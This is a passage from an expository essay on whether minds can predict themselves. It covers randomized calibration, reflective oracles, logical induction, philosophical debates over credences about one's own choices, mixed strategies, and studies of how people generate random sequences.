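In the five rounds with a forecast of 50%, a 1 never came up. In the other five, the forecasts averaged 41%, and a 1 came up every time.

The outputs alternate, so an onlooker could soon predict them. But if the forecaster noticed the pattern and gave 1 a probability of zero in round 11, the opponent would output 1. Against this opponent, the forecast of any forecaster that follows a fixed rule will be off by at least 1/2 in every round.

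### Hiding the forecast

The forecaster can still be calibrated in the long run if it chooses its forecasts partly at random, as Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). The opponent may know the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far, but must choose the output before learning which forecast the forecaster has drawn.

This helps because it can limit how much a gambler wins by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the output is 1, and its price in dollars equals the forecast. The gambler buys a ticket when the forecast is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise. Against a forecaster with a fixed rule, the gambler makes at least 50 cents a round. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether the forecast is 25% or 60%, an example from Hart (2015). If the opponent outputs 1, the gambler gains 75 cents half the time and loses 40 cents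 half the time. If the opponent outputs 0, the gambler loses 25 cents half the time and gains 60 cents half the time. The average gain is 17.5 cents either way. With forecasts of 49% and 51%, it falls to 1 cent.

The forecaster would need a different mixture of forecasts against other gamblers. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) outlines a general proof by Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer. If the forecaster knew the probability that the opponent would output 1, it could announce that probability, and no bet against it would make money on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that some random way of choosing forecasts does almost as well without this knowledge.

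The forecasts also have to become more and more precise. V'yugin proves that if a forecaster uses a fixed scale, such as whole percentages, some sequence of outputs will keep it from becoming perfectly calibrated, even if it randomizes. The remaining error is small, however, and shrinks as the scale gets finer.

The escape depends on hiding the random draw from the opponent. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that if the opponent also sees the draw, the forecaster may do as badly as one that doesn't randomize. This is a serious obstacle for a contrary mind that forecasts itself. If a walker tosses a coin, settles on a forecast of 51% for the left path and then acts against that forecast, he is playing Dawid's game again. Randomizing would help only if the part of him that chose the path did not know how the coin had landed.

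Gupta and Ramdas also showed that a forecaster can be calibrated to within a chosen margin using a fixed rule, without randomness, if it may announce two nearby probabilities, such as 49% and 51%, and is scored on whichever is closer to the outcome. Its remaining error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for the best randomized forecasters under the usual scoring.

### A device that can answer questions about itself

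Programs run into the same difficulty when they try to predict each other. If each simulates the other, neither finishes. A halting oracle doesn't solve this, because it can't in general predict programs that consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) therefore defines a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device.

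A question consists of a program M and a probability p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. A reflective oracle must follow three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle says yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle says no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. If the oracle returns yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

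If 1 − a is above 1/2, the oracle must always say yes, so a is 1 and 1 − a is 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − a is below 1/2, the oracle must always say no, so a is 0 and 1 − a is 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore 1 − a must be exactly 1/2. The oracle must answer this question as if by tossing a fair coin, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

If the program queries the oracle about a probability of 0.7 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning shows that the program must output 1 exactly 70% of the time. If a program repeats the oracle's answer about itself instead of reversing it, the oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or toss a fair coin without contradiction. This program resembles Yudkowsky's calculator, and different reflective oracles may treat it differently.

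The reversing program is random to itself by construction. Even with its own complete code and an oracle that never gives a wrong answer, it can forecast its output no better than the base rate of 50%. Asking the oracle in advance doesn't help, because its repeated answers to the same question are independent of one another.

The program contains no instruction to toss a coin. Its output is random only because Fallenstein and colleagues allowed the oracle to answer randomly when the probability is exactly p.

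### Whether such an oracle could exist

The oracle's answers affect the programs it is answering questions about, so it has to be proved that one oracle could answer every such question consistently. The proof starts with any list of probabilities for the oracle's answers. The list determines how every program behaves, and this behavior determines which answers would have been correct. If the original list is one of the correct ones, it describes a reflective oracle. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such list exists.

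The theorem applies only because the oracle may use any odds when the probability is exactly p. On the graph of the contrary device, this freedom fills the jump at 1/2 with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal. Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, depends on similar mathematics. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions always play such an equilibrium.

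This proof doesn't explain how to build an oracle. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. This means a program can keep revising its estimate of each of the oracle's probabilities so that it approaches the right value, but in general nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is.

### The grain of truth problem

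*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to solve an old problem about players who learn to predict each other. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeatedly play the same game and update their beliefs about each other will come close to a Nash equilibrium if each begins with a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability for the way the others will actually play.

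This condition is hard to meet because the players' strategies depend on their beliefs. Suppose each player considers every strategy that an ordinary program could follow. An ordinary program generally can't work out the best response to such a broad range of strategies, so players who respond optimally would be using strategies that the others had ruled out from the start.

Wyeth and colleagues instead let the players consider every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle could follow. This set includes all the ordinary computable strategies as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole set, so no player's strategy has to fall outside what the others consider possible. The researchers also prove a version for players who don't at first know the rules of the game, or even that other players exist. These players need to experiment, so they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random,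 weighted by how probable they think it is, and act on it for a while.

Earlier theorems that seemed to rule out any large set of strategies assumed that for every randomized strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomized strategy gives a reasonable probability. The new set violates this assumption because it contains a strategy built by diagonalization. On turn t, this strategy queries the oracle for what program number t would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set has a number, so each eventually makes a move that the diagonal strategy would never make.

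The same work covers an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that other researchers proposed in 2023, learns a model of its own behavior and uses it to predict what it will do later. It then chooses the next move that looks best given that prediction, instead of planning all its future moves. Its proposers had assumed that the agent's real behavior was among the possibilities it considered. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a set of strategies that satisfies this assumption. They suggest that human planning is similar, because people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

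An agent of this kind isn't usually random to itself. When the agent estimates that one option is better, the oracle has to give a definite answer, and the agent takes that option. Its choice can be random only when the options are exactly tied.

### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a reasoner that is an ordinary deterministic program, though an extremely slow one, and needs no oracle. It gives a probability to every statement in a mathematical language, including claims about what long programs will output and about the reasoner's own probabilities. It revises these probabilities each day.

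Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 30% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems one by one.

A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses do not. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" is proved on day 10, but its price stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day has risked at most $5 by then, and makes 50 cents on every share bought afterwards. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

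*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition behind this definition. If an efficient program could find a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader could use that program to make money. The prices must therefore come to reflect every such pattern. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. A logical inductor will eventually assign a probability near 1 to the claim that the output for each new input is one of these numbers, long before anyone could finish running the program on that input.

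Some mathematical facts have no pattern that an efficient trader can use. Consider a series of statements of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", about digits so remote that nobody can calculate them in time. If no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an endless series of these statements in which the share of true ones differs from 10%, then the prices of successive statements approach 10 cents.

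A logical inductor is also calibrated in a limited sense. If it gives infinitely many statements a probability close to 80%, and the share of them that are true converges, it converges to 80%. But the share may never converge. Suppose one remote digit determines whether the next 10 statements are all true or all false, another determines the next 100, another the next 1,000, and so on. A probability of 50% may be reasonable for each statement, but after a block of a billion true ones, the share that are true will be far above 50%.

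### A statement about its own price

A market could trade shares in a statement that is true if and only if the statement's own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents, the statement is true, and anyone who buys a share makes 60 cents. At 50 cents or more, it is false, and anyone who sells a share makes money. This is Dawid's game with the price as the forecast, so a deterministic market seems bound to lose.

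Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. One trader might buy one share for every 10 cents the price is below 50 cents, and sell at the same rate above 50 cents. At 49.99 cents, it buys only a thousandth of a share and makes about a twentieth of a cent. At exactly 50 cents, it doesn't trade. Other traders may respond more sharply, but any trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The reasoner combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

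If the market prices a new statement of this kind each day, the prices approach 50 cents. If the share of these statements that are true converges, it must converge to one half. The reasoner also becomes nearly certain that each price is between 49 and 51 cents, but still assigns a probability of about 50% to the price being below 50 cents.

A deterministic reasoner can therefore have stable, calibrated uncertainty about itself. These statements appear random under any forecasting method that an efficient trader could use, but their truth isn't a matter of chance. An outsider with a faster computer could run the same program, read the price to enough decimal places and see whether each statement was true.

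Dawid's argument still holds, because sorting the statements by whether their exact price was below 50 cents separates all the true ones from all the false ones. The logical inductor meets its own standard because that standard excludes traders who switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

### Does self-reference force randomness?

Self-reference alone doesn't make a reasoner uncertain. A program that repeats the oracle's answer about itself can be certain of its output. Even when a program reverses the oracle's answer, nothing has to be random unless that answer must be exactly right. An oracle that was allowed to be wrong could always say yes about the reversing program, which would then make that answer wrong by always outputting 0.

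A reasoner can also give no answer, as happens when Yudkowsky's calculator simulates itself forever. A reasoner that only has to be right to within a small margin can do without randomness, as logical induction and forecasts given as ranges both show. So the reversing program's randomness seems to come mainly from requiring the oracle to always answer and never be wrong.

Real minds don't have to meet that demand. Wyeth and colleagues note that people have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning must stop somewhere. They offer reflective oracles as one possible model of how it stops. They find it hard to justify assuming that different players share an oracle, though the assumption is more reasonable for one agent modeling itself. But reasoning can also stop in a fixed, predictable way, as it did when Lloyd's deciders missed their deadline.

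Logical induction at least runs on an ordinary computer, but Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently and has no way to select which questions are worth working on. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that might be. The theorems therefore show that a deterministic mind can be uncertain about itself without contradiction, but not how accurately a particular person can predict their own choices.

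Even perfect calibration would not show that a mind was random to itself. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day, and both are perfectly calibrated. A woman who alternates between tea and coffee might likewise give each a probability of 50% every morning. Her forecasts would be calibrated, but her choice would not be random to her, because she could predict it by remembering what she drank the day before.

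## A person deciding what to do

The woman who gives tea a probability of 50% each morning makes her forecast before she chooses a drink. Some philosophers think she has to give up the forecast once she starts choosing, because a person deciding between tea and coffee has no credence that she will choose tea. Eagle's definition of randomness compares a credence that uses the present evidence with one that doesn't. If she has neither, her choice is not random to her, even though she doesn't foresee it.

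An *option-credence* is a person's credence about which of their present options they will choose. The title of Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) is the usual slogan against such credences. Rabinowicz separates two claims in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). The weak thesis is that people who are still choosing cannot be certain which option they will choose. The strong thesis, which Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defend, is that they cannot assign probabilities to their options. Both claims concern only the choice a person is making now. Levi accepts that someone can estimate on Monday what they will choose on Friday.

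### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn's first argument, from 1977, starts from the usual way of measuring credences by betting prices. Suppose a gambler is equally willing to buy or sell for $90 a ticket that pays $200 if it rains tomorrow. The gambler's betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and so their credence in rain is also 0.45.

Tickets on one's own choices don't work like this. Suppose a woman can choose option A, which is worth 10 to her, or option B, which is worth 9. Without a bet, she should choose A. Then someone offers her a ticket that costs 1 and pays 4 if she chooses B. With the ticket, B brings her 9 + 4 − 1 = 12, so she should buy it and choose B, even if she had been almost sure of choosing A. Her purchase therefore doesn't show that her credence in B was at least 1/4, as it normally would.

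| Price | Payout if she chooses B | Price ÷ payout | B's value with the ticket | Should she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 12 | Yes |
| 9 | 12 | 0.75 | 12 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 9.6 | No |

The tickets in the top and bottom rows have the same ratio of price to payout, but she should buy only one of them. Whether a ticket is worth buying depends on its net gain, not on this ratio, so no ratio measures her credence in B. Spohn concluded that she has no such credence.

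Rabinowicz points out that this argument assumes she is sure to choose B once she holds the ticket. If she might still choose A, she could lose 9 on one ticket and only 1 on another, so the price matters. But even the weak thesis rules out her being sure of her own choice.

In a more careful version of the argument, the offer only makes her more likely to choose B, which changes the credence it is meant to measure. Rabinowicz replies that this reasoning would also rule out credences about her future choices. A ticket on an option she might choose next Friday would also give her a reason to choose it, yet most people agree that she can have credences about Friday. We could measure those by imagining that she will forget the ticket as soon as she has bought it, but with a present choice she has no time to forget.

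Rabinowicz therefore grants that people have no ordinary betting rates for their present options, but denies that every credence has to be a betting rate. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, agrees, and gives an example that involves no deliberation. Hájek is highly confident of falling asleep tonight. A million-dollar bet on it would keep Hájek awake, so making the bet would lower that confidence. This doesn't show that people have no credence about falling asleep on ordinary nights.

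Rabinowicz also describes a bet that someone could make while deliberating without disturbing the deliberation. Suppose the woman commits herself to a ticket on B that costs 3 and pays 10, but the other party will decide later whether she must buy it or sell it. Since she has no idea which, the commitment gives her no extra reason to choose either option. If her credence in B is 0.3, she would break even on average whether she buys or sells, so she can safely agree. At a price of 4 she would lose 1 on average as the buyer. A cautious person would therefore accept only a price that matches her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant of what the other party will do, so the method shows what an option-credence could mean but is not a practical way to measure one.

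### From a betting rate to certainty

Levi uses a ticket on the better option instead. Suppose it pays 3 if the woman chooses A. If she buys it at a price P and then chooses A, she ends up with

10 + 3 − P

At any price up to 3, this is at least 10, and she can do no better. She should therefore be willing to pay 3, which makes her betting rate for A equal to 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will choose A. By the weak thesis, B is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning removes the worse options from every choice, which leaves the rules of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi gives up option-credences to avoid this result.

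Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to buy the ticket and choose A without being willing to buy the ticket alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle, for example, may be happy to swerve and accelerate together, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi answers that the woman can have no such doubt, because she chooses the ticket and A as a package. She would be considering the bet on its own only if she were predicting her behavior instead of deciding it.

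This answer seems right about the bets, but it weakens the argument. If she buys the ticket as part of a package, the price she will pay depends on how much she prefers A, not on how confident she is. Levi accepts that such a betting rate would not reveal a degree of belief. Rabinowicz had already drawn the same lesson and used it to defend option-credences.

Hájek finds other gaps in the argument. People needn't be certain that they will choose rationally, and experience usually gives them some reason to doubt it. Even someone who was certain might still be deliberating to find out which option is rational. And a diner who is sure she will order the red wine is still able to order the white, so an option does not stop being one just because she is certain not to take it.

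### Whether the credence has any use

Spohn gives a simpler argument in a passage that Hájek quotes. People pick whichever act appeals to them most, however likely they were to pick it, so there is no point in giving the act a probability.

White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* illustrates this with someone wondering whether to get out of bed. She thinks she will probably stay there. If this prediction persuades her to get up, she will no longer believe it, and so she loses her reason for getting up. The prediction isn't a reason to stay either, because she can make it false by getting up. Levi accordingly calls credences about which option one will choose a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that doesn't help with the deliberation, but he doesn't say they are incoherent.

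Rabinowicz replies that a credence needn't disappear just because it is useless. Suppose that on Monday someone had good evidence that she would probably choose tea on Friday. On Friday she still remembers the evidence, and starting to deliberate has not refuted it. The credence may even save her time, since she needn't think hard about an unattractive option she is very unlikely to choose.

Hájek adds that people readily compare the probabilities of their own options. A diner thinks she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have both than to drink a shot of petrol. If someone is choosing between jobs at two universities and one dean offers an extra $10,000, it is natural for her to think she is more likely to go there, even though she hasn't decided.

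Some theories also use option-credences. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory assesses an option by how probable each result is if one takes it, which Jeffrey calculates as P(result and option) ÷ P(option). The denominator is an option-credence, so the calculation can't be done without one. This is weak support for option-credences, however, because one can treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from this ratio, as Hájek prefers to do.

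Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation gives them a more important role. Skyrms describes a person whose option-credences shift step by step as one option and then another looks better. A case called Death in Damascus shows how this could work. A traveler must spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo. Death is already waiting in one of them, having predicted where he will go, and such predictions are right 90% of the time. If the traveler's credence that he will go to Aleppo is p, his credence that Death is in Aleppo should be

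0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

When p is 0.7, this is 0.66, so Damascus looks safer and he starts to lean toward it. But if he leans too far, Aleppo looks safer. The two towns look equally safe only at p = 0.5. Hájek describes a theory by Frank Arntzenius on which rational deliberation can end there, with the traveler giving each town a probability of one half.

Spohn told Rabinowicz that such examples treat decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, which it was never fit to be. That reply narrows Spohn's conclusion to the claim that option-credences don't help to rank the options once a person knows what each would bring. They may still describe how the person comes to know this, and in the traveler's case they affect what he has reason to do.

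### Looking through the question

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the strong thesis. They first answer the complaint that credences shouldn't vanish when someone starts deliberating. In their example, the detective Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is 75% sure now, and she has no new figure yet. Anyone who takes time to revise a belief may have such a gap, and deliberating is one way to revise a belief about what one will do.

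This shows only that a gap would be harmless. To show that deliberation produces one, Liu and Price appeal to what philosophers call the transparency of one's own mind. A person who wonders whether she believes it is raining simply looks out of the window, because for her the question about the belief becomes a question about the weather. If she wondered whether a friend believed it, she would have to think about the friend. The philosopher Richard Moran argues that the same is true of action. A person who asks "What am I going to do now?" normally answers by considering what would be best to do.

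Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He can answer the first question by deciding and the second by guessing. Then the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. Now he can answer the second question only by deciding again, so it is not separate from the first. His phone might predict his order from past breakfasts, but its forecast is not his answer because the phone is not responsible for the order.

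*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) argues that much of the dispute over option-credences is about words. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends option-credences, treats a growing intention as a kind of belief that makes itself true. Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the betting account of credence in the 1920s, didn't count intentions as beliefs at all. Yet both allow that people are entitled, while deliberating, to set aside evidence about what they are likely to do.

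Transparency explains why it would be odd for the guest to decide what to order by counting past breakfasts. But it doesn't explain why he couldn't also notice, while making up his mind, that he has ordered toast on 90 of the last 100 mornings, and be fairly confident that he will order it again. Liu and Price could answer that this confidence is not a credence in their sense. But whether a choice is random to a person depends on the best forecast that person could reasonably make, and the guest could have made this one before he began deliberating, so the gap, if there is one, lasts only while he deliberates.

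### A resolution likely to fail

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova complains that Hájek's examples are too easy, since someone who decides on red wine can easily go on to drink it. Vavova borrows a harder case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which would require months of training, and she has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep this one, she seems to believe against her evidence, but if she believes she won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it.

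A second runner always keeps her resolutions, but she can take part only if she wins a place in a lottery, and her chance of winning is also 30%. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women. But the first runner would be wrong to think of her training as a lottery, because whether she keeps it up depends on her. Vavova concludes that deliberation makes prediction more complicated but not impossible, and suggests that the first runner might be entitled to a credence above 30%, though this would violate the Principal Principle.

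The contrast is real, but it doesn't seem to justify a higher probability. The first runner can improve her odds, for example by finding a training partner, and if she does, both she and the bookmaker should revise their forecasts. Until then, her training is up to her only in the way that keeping her broken resolutions was. The case also doesn't support the strong thesis, because it concerns choices she will make over months, and Levi allows people to predict their later choices.

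Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, explains the difference by separating two questions. Anyone could ask *whether the runner will* train, and evidence such as her record answers it. Only she can settle *whether to* train, by considering the reasons for and against it. Each answer gives her a view of her future. If she decides to run at seven tomorrow, she normally expects to be out at seven, and she bases this expectation on her reasons for running, not on statistics about herself. Philosophers call this knowing an action by deciding on it.

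Neither route can replace the other. Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists implant a chip in a lazy walker and promise to make him decide, at 7:30 each morning, to go for a walk. One cold morning he settles on the couch, still confident that the neuroscientists will change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks he might as well go. He was sure beforehand that he would decide to go, but he still had to decide.

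If this is possible, the weak thesis is false. A defender could say that anyone so sure must secretly have decided already. Hieronymi replies with the example of a person who trusts a friend's prediction that she will adopt a child, but does not yet see the reasons in the way the friend expects her to. As she comes to see them, her confidence in the friend should grow, and she does not have to forget the prediction at any point.

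The runner is less fortunate, because her record suggests she won't finish even though she has reason to. On Hieronymi's account, her problem is that she can't count on herself, and there is nothing wrong with her knowing it. She can use the prediction to plan, for example by betting a friend that she will finish.

White considers when a plan may go further and give up the best course because of a predicted failure. Suppose that training fully and running the marathon would be worth 10 to her, running a 10-kilometer race instead would be worth 4, and entering the marathon but giving up the training would be worth −5, because she might injure herself. With a 30% chance of keeping up the training, entering is worth

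0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5

on average, so the shorter race looks wiser. White would accept this reasoning, because the wish to avoid injury doesn't conflict with the best course, in which she trains properly. But she shouldn't skip today's run to enjoy a lie-in on the grounds that she will give up sooner or later anyway. The pleasure of lying in was already among the reasons against training, and the reasons for training outweighed it. White calls this an anti-opportunism constraint, since it stops people from treating their own expected failures as an opportunity.

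### Askell's thesis

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, proposes a thesis that is weaker than the strong thesis in one way, since it allows that people can sometimes predict what they are deliberating about. It is broader in another way, since it also covers predictions by other people. According to this thesis, if an agent is free to choose, it will not always be possible to predict the choice, even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent's way of deciding is not stochastic.

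The argument concerns a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, and a rebel named Bob, who treats forecasts as the opponent in Dawid's game does: he does whatever he learns is less than 50% likely, and nothing else. Researchers ask the machine what Bob will do after seeing its answer. Askell identifies three assumptions that can't all be true:

- Some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
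- Some process always does something other than what a prediction fed to it says.
- The second process can run with the first one's prediction as its input.

Askell finds it most natural to give up the first. That seems right, but it doesn't establish the thesis as stated. Anyone who knows Bob's rule and sees the machine's answer can predict him perfectly, as with the contrary lamp, as long as Bob never learns of this second prediction. The argument also doesn't depend on Bob's freedom, since the lamp would make the machine's prediction wrong just as well.

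Askell also considers a Bob who is his own prediction machine, and notes that he may be unable to defy his own predictions. If, after deciding and before acting, he can't help forming an accurate belief about what he will do, he always acts as he finally expects to. This fits the idea that we know what we will do by deciding to do it. A man who opposed every expectation, including those that came with his own decisions, would never stick to a decision long enough to do anything on purpose. Askell thinks the thesis may be true but isn't much of a worry, since it fails to predict agents only where the prediction affects what they do.

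### What is open before a decision

Before she decides, the runner feels that it is still open whether she will enter the marathon. A future is open to a person, in this sense, if it depends on a decision the person has yet to make. This is different from not knowing what will happen. Hieronymi describes a patient with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming fatal, whatever the patient does. The patient doesn't know what will happen, but has nothing to decide. The walker with the chip still has a decision to make, even though he knows what it will be.

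People deciding what to do usually don't know what they will choose, because most don't have a chip or a perfectly reliable friend to tell them. They often can't know until they have weighed the options, which may take all the time they have. Even when they can't foresee a choice, it is seldom random to them. Suppose the runner made a quarter of her past resolutions with a partner and kept 60% of those, but kept only 20% of the ones she made alone. Her base rate is then 30%. If she has a partner this time, she can use that evidence to raise her forecast to 60%.

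Openness also does not require physical chance. The runner would have to weigh the race against the early mornings and sore knees even if her brain's present state already determined her decision.

The traveler fleeing Death comes closest to making a choice that is both open and random to him. If he has no habit of favoring one town over the other, then given everything he knows, he is 50% likely to choose each, and he still has to pick a road.

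## People and rats trying to act unpredictably

The traveler fleeing Death, a goalkeeper and a poker player would all like to be unpredictable. Game theorists study their problem with a game called matching pennies. Two players, Rowena and Colin, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show it. Rowena wins Colin's penny if the pennies match, and Colin wins hers if they differ.

If Colin can tell that Rowena shows heads 60% of the time, he can win 60% of the rounds by always showing tails. Rowena can prevent him from gaining an advantage only by showing heads half the time, and the same is true for Colin. The game's only Nash equilibrium is therefore for each player to show heads with probability 1/2. Game theorists call a probability distribution over a player's possible actions a *mixed strategy*.

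### What a mixed strategy describes

If Colin is equally likely to show either side of his penny, Rowena wins half the time whatever she does. The equilibrium therefore gives her no reason to toss her penny, though the obvious reading is that she should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, it is controversial whether a mixed strategy describes a player who really randomizes or only the opponents' uncertainty about that player.

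The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 how the second reading could work. Suppose that in each round Rowena and Colin each have a whim for one side of the coin, worth at most a tenth of a penny to them. Neither can detect the other's whim, and the whims favor heads as often as tails. Since Colin seems equally likely to show either side, Rowena follows her whim. She knows which side she will show, but Colin can only assign heads a probability of 1/2.

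In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) treat a player's mixed strategy as the other player's *conjecture* about what that player will do. Each player chooses a definite action, without randomizing. They prove that if two players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

Matching pennies shows why. Suppose Colin thinks there is a 60% chance that Rowena will show heads. He wants to differ from her, so he will show tails. Rowena wants to match him. She knows his conjecture and that he is rational, so she is sure he will show tails and will show tails herself. But Colin knows this about her, so he can't still think heads is 60% likely. Any conjecture other than 50% leads to a similar contradiction.

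This model assumes that each player is certain of their own action, so Rowena's choice can be random for Colin but never for her. Unpredictable play therefore doesn't require a mind that is random to itself. Levi would say instead that Rowena has no credence about her choice while she is still making it.

### When an agent gains by randomizing

There is a general argument that nobody needs to randomize. A goalkeeper who thinks the kicker is 55% likely to shoot right can expect to guess correctly 55% of the time by diving right, 45% by diving left and 50% by tossing a coin. The expected result of choosing at random is an average of the options' expected results, so it can't be better than the best option.

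Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, accepts the argument but finds two reasons to randomize anyway. First, the goalkeeper may not have time to form a sensible probability, or may suspect that the kicker is better at this kind of reasoning. A random dive at least guarantees an even chance of picking the right side. The second reason is limited memory, which applies even to an agent that reasons perfectly.

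In Icard's example, an agent watches tosses of a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. The agent must keep guessing which coin it is, but its memory has only two states, one for each guess. Without randomness, its best strategy is to guess 99% until the first tails appears and then guess 90% forever. After 100 tosses it is right about 68% of the time. But even the 99% coin eventually lands tails, so after 500 tosses the agent does barely better than chance.

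The agent can fix this by switching back to 99% with a probability of about 3% whenever it is guessing 90% and sees heads. It is then right about 77% of the time, however long it watches. An agent with more memory could do better by counting the tails, so randomness here substitutes for memory that this agent lacks.

### People asked for random sequences

When people try to produce a random sequence, they switch too often. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) cites the psychologist Lola Lopes, who in 1982 put the typical rate of alternation between two options at about 60%. A fair coin alternates half the time. This small difference makes long runs rarer. If someone switches 60% of the time regardless of what came before, about one run in 16 lasts for at least four choices, compared with one in eight for a coin.

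One explanation is that people expect even a short sequence to balance out. The economist Matthew Rabin modeled this as drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If the urn starts with three 1s and three 0s, the probability of a 0 is 3/5 after one 1 and 3/4 after two 1s.

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) tested such models on a much larger scale. The researchers asked 638 people to each produce dozens of strings of eight imaginary coin flips, and told them they would be paid only if a computer could not confidently identify the flips as human. After removing people who were clearly not trying, the researchers had 21,975 strings.

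An earlier paper on the same problem, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), used Rabin's model and a related one to forecast the eighth flip from the first seven. It scored each forecast by squared error, so always saying 50% gives 0.25. The models did only slightly better, with errors between 0.2491 and 0.2495. A calibrated forecaster who said 53% or 47% every time would score 0.2491.

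Forecasts fitted to one person's habits can be much more accurate. *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020) reports an achievable accuracy of about 64% on average for people told to randomize. That leaves about 0.94 bits of uncertainty per choice, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. People are poor randomizers by that standard, but most of what they produce remains unpredictable to these programs.

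Competition may help people act less predictably. Icard cites a 1992 experiment by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu in which people playing against each other for money avoided most of the easily detected patterns. But *Predicting human-generated bitstreams* found little difference between people who saw their running gains and losses against a computer and people who just wrote down a sequence, so feedback alone evidently doesn't stop people from falling into patterns.

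A woman who switches buttons 64% of the time can usually remember her last choice. If she also knows about her habit, her credence that she will press left next should be 64% after pressing right and 36% after pressing left, so the choice is not random to her by Eagle's definition. She might try to correct the habit once she notices it, but then she needs a new forecast that accounts for the correction.

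The study also found a few people whose choices none of the predictors could guess better than chance. The predictors used only past choices, so these people may not have been random to themselves. For example, someone could silently recite a poem and choose left whenever the next word had an odd number of letters. A program without the poem might find no pattern, but the person could work out several choices in advance.

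Imperfect randomness is good enough for some purposes. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) reports Bell experiments in which members of the public supplied the 0s and 1s that set the measuring devices. These settings need to be independent of the photons, which they can be even if people's choices follow patterns. To encourage variety, participants played against a program that used their last one, two or three bits to predict the next, choosing the bit that would complete the player's most frequent pattern.

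### The machines at Bell Labs

Engineers had built machines to play this game in the 1950s. David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs made one from relays, the electrical switches used in telephone exchanges, and called it SEER, for "sequence extrapolating robot". His colleague Claude Shannon then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays.

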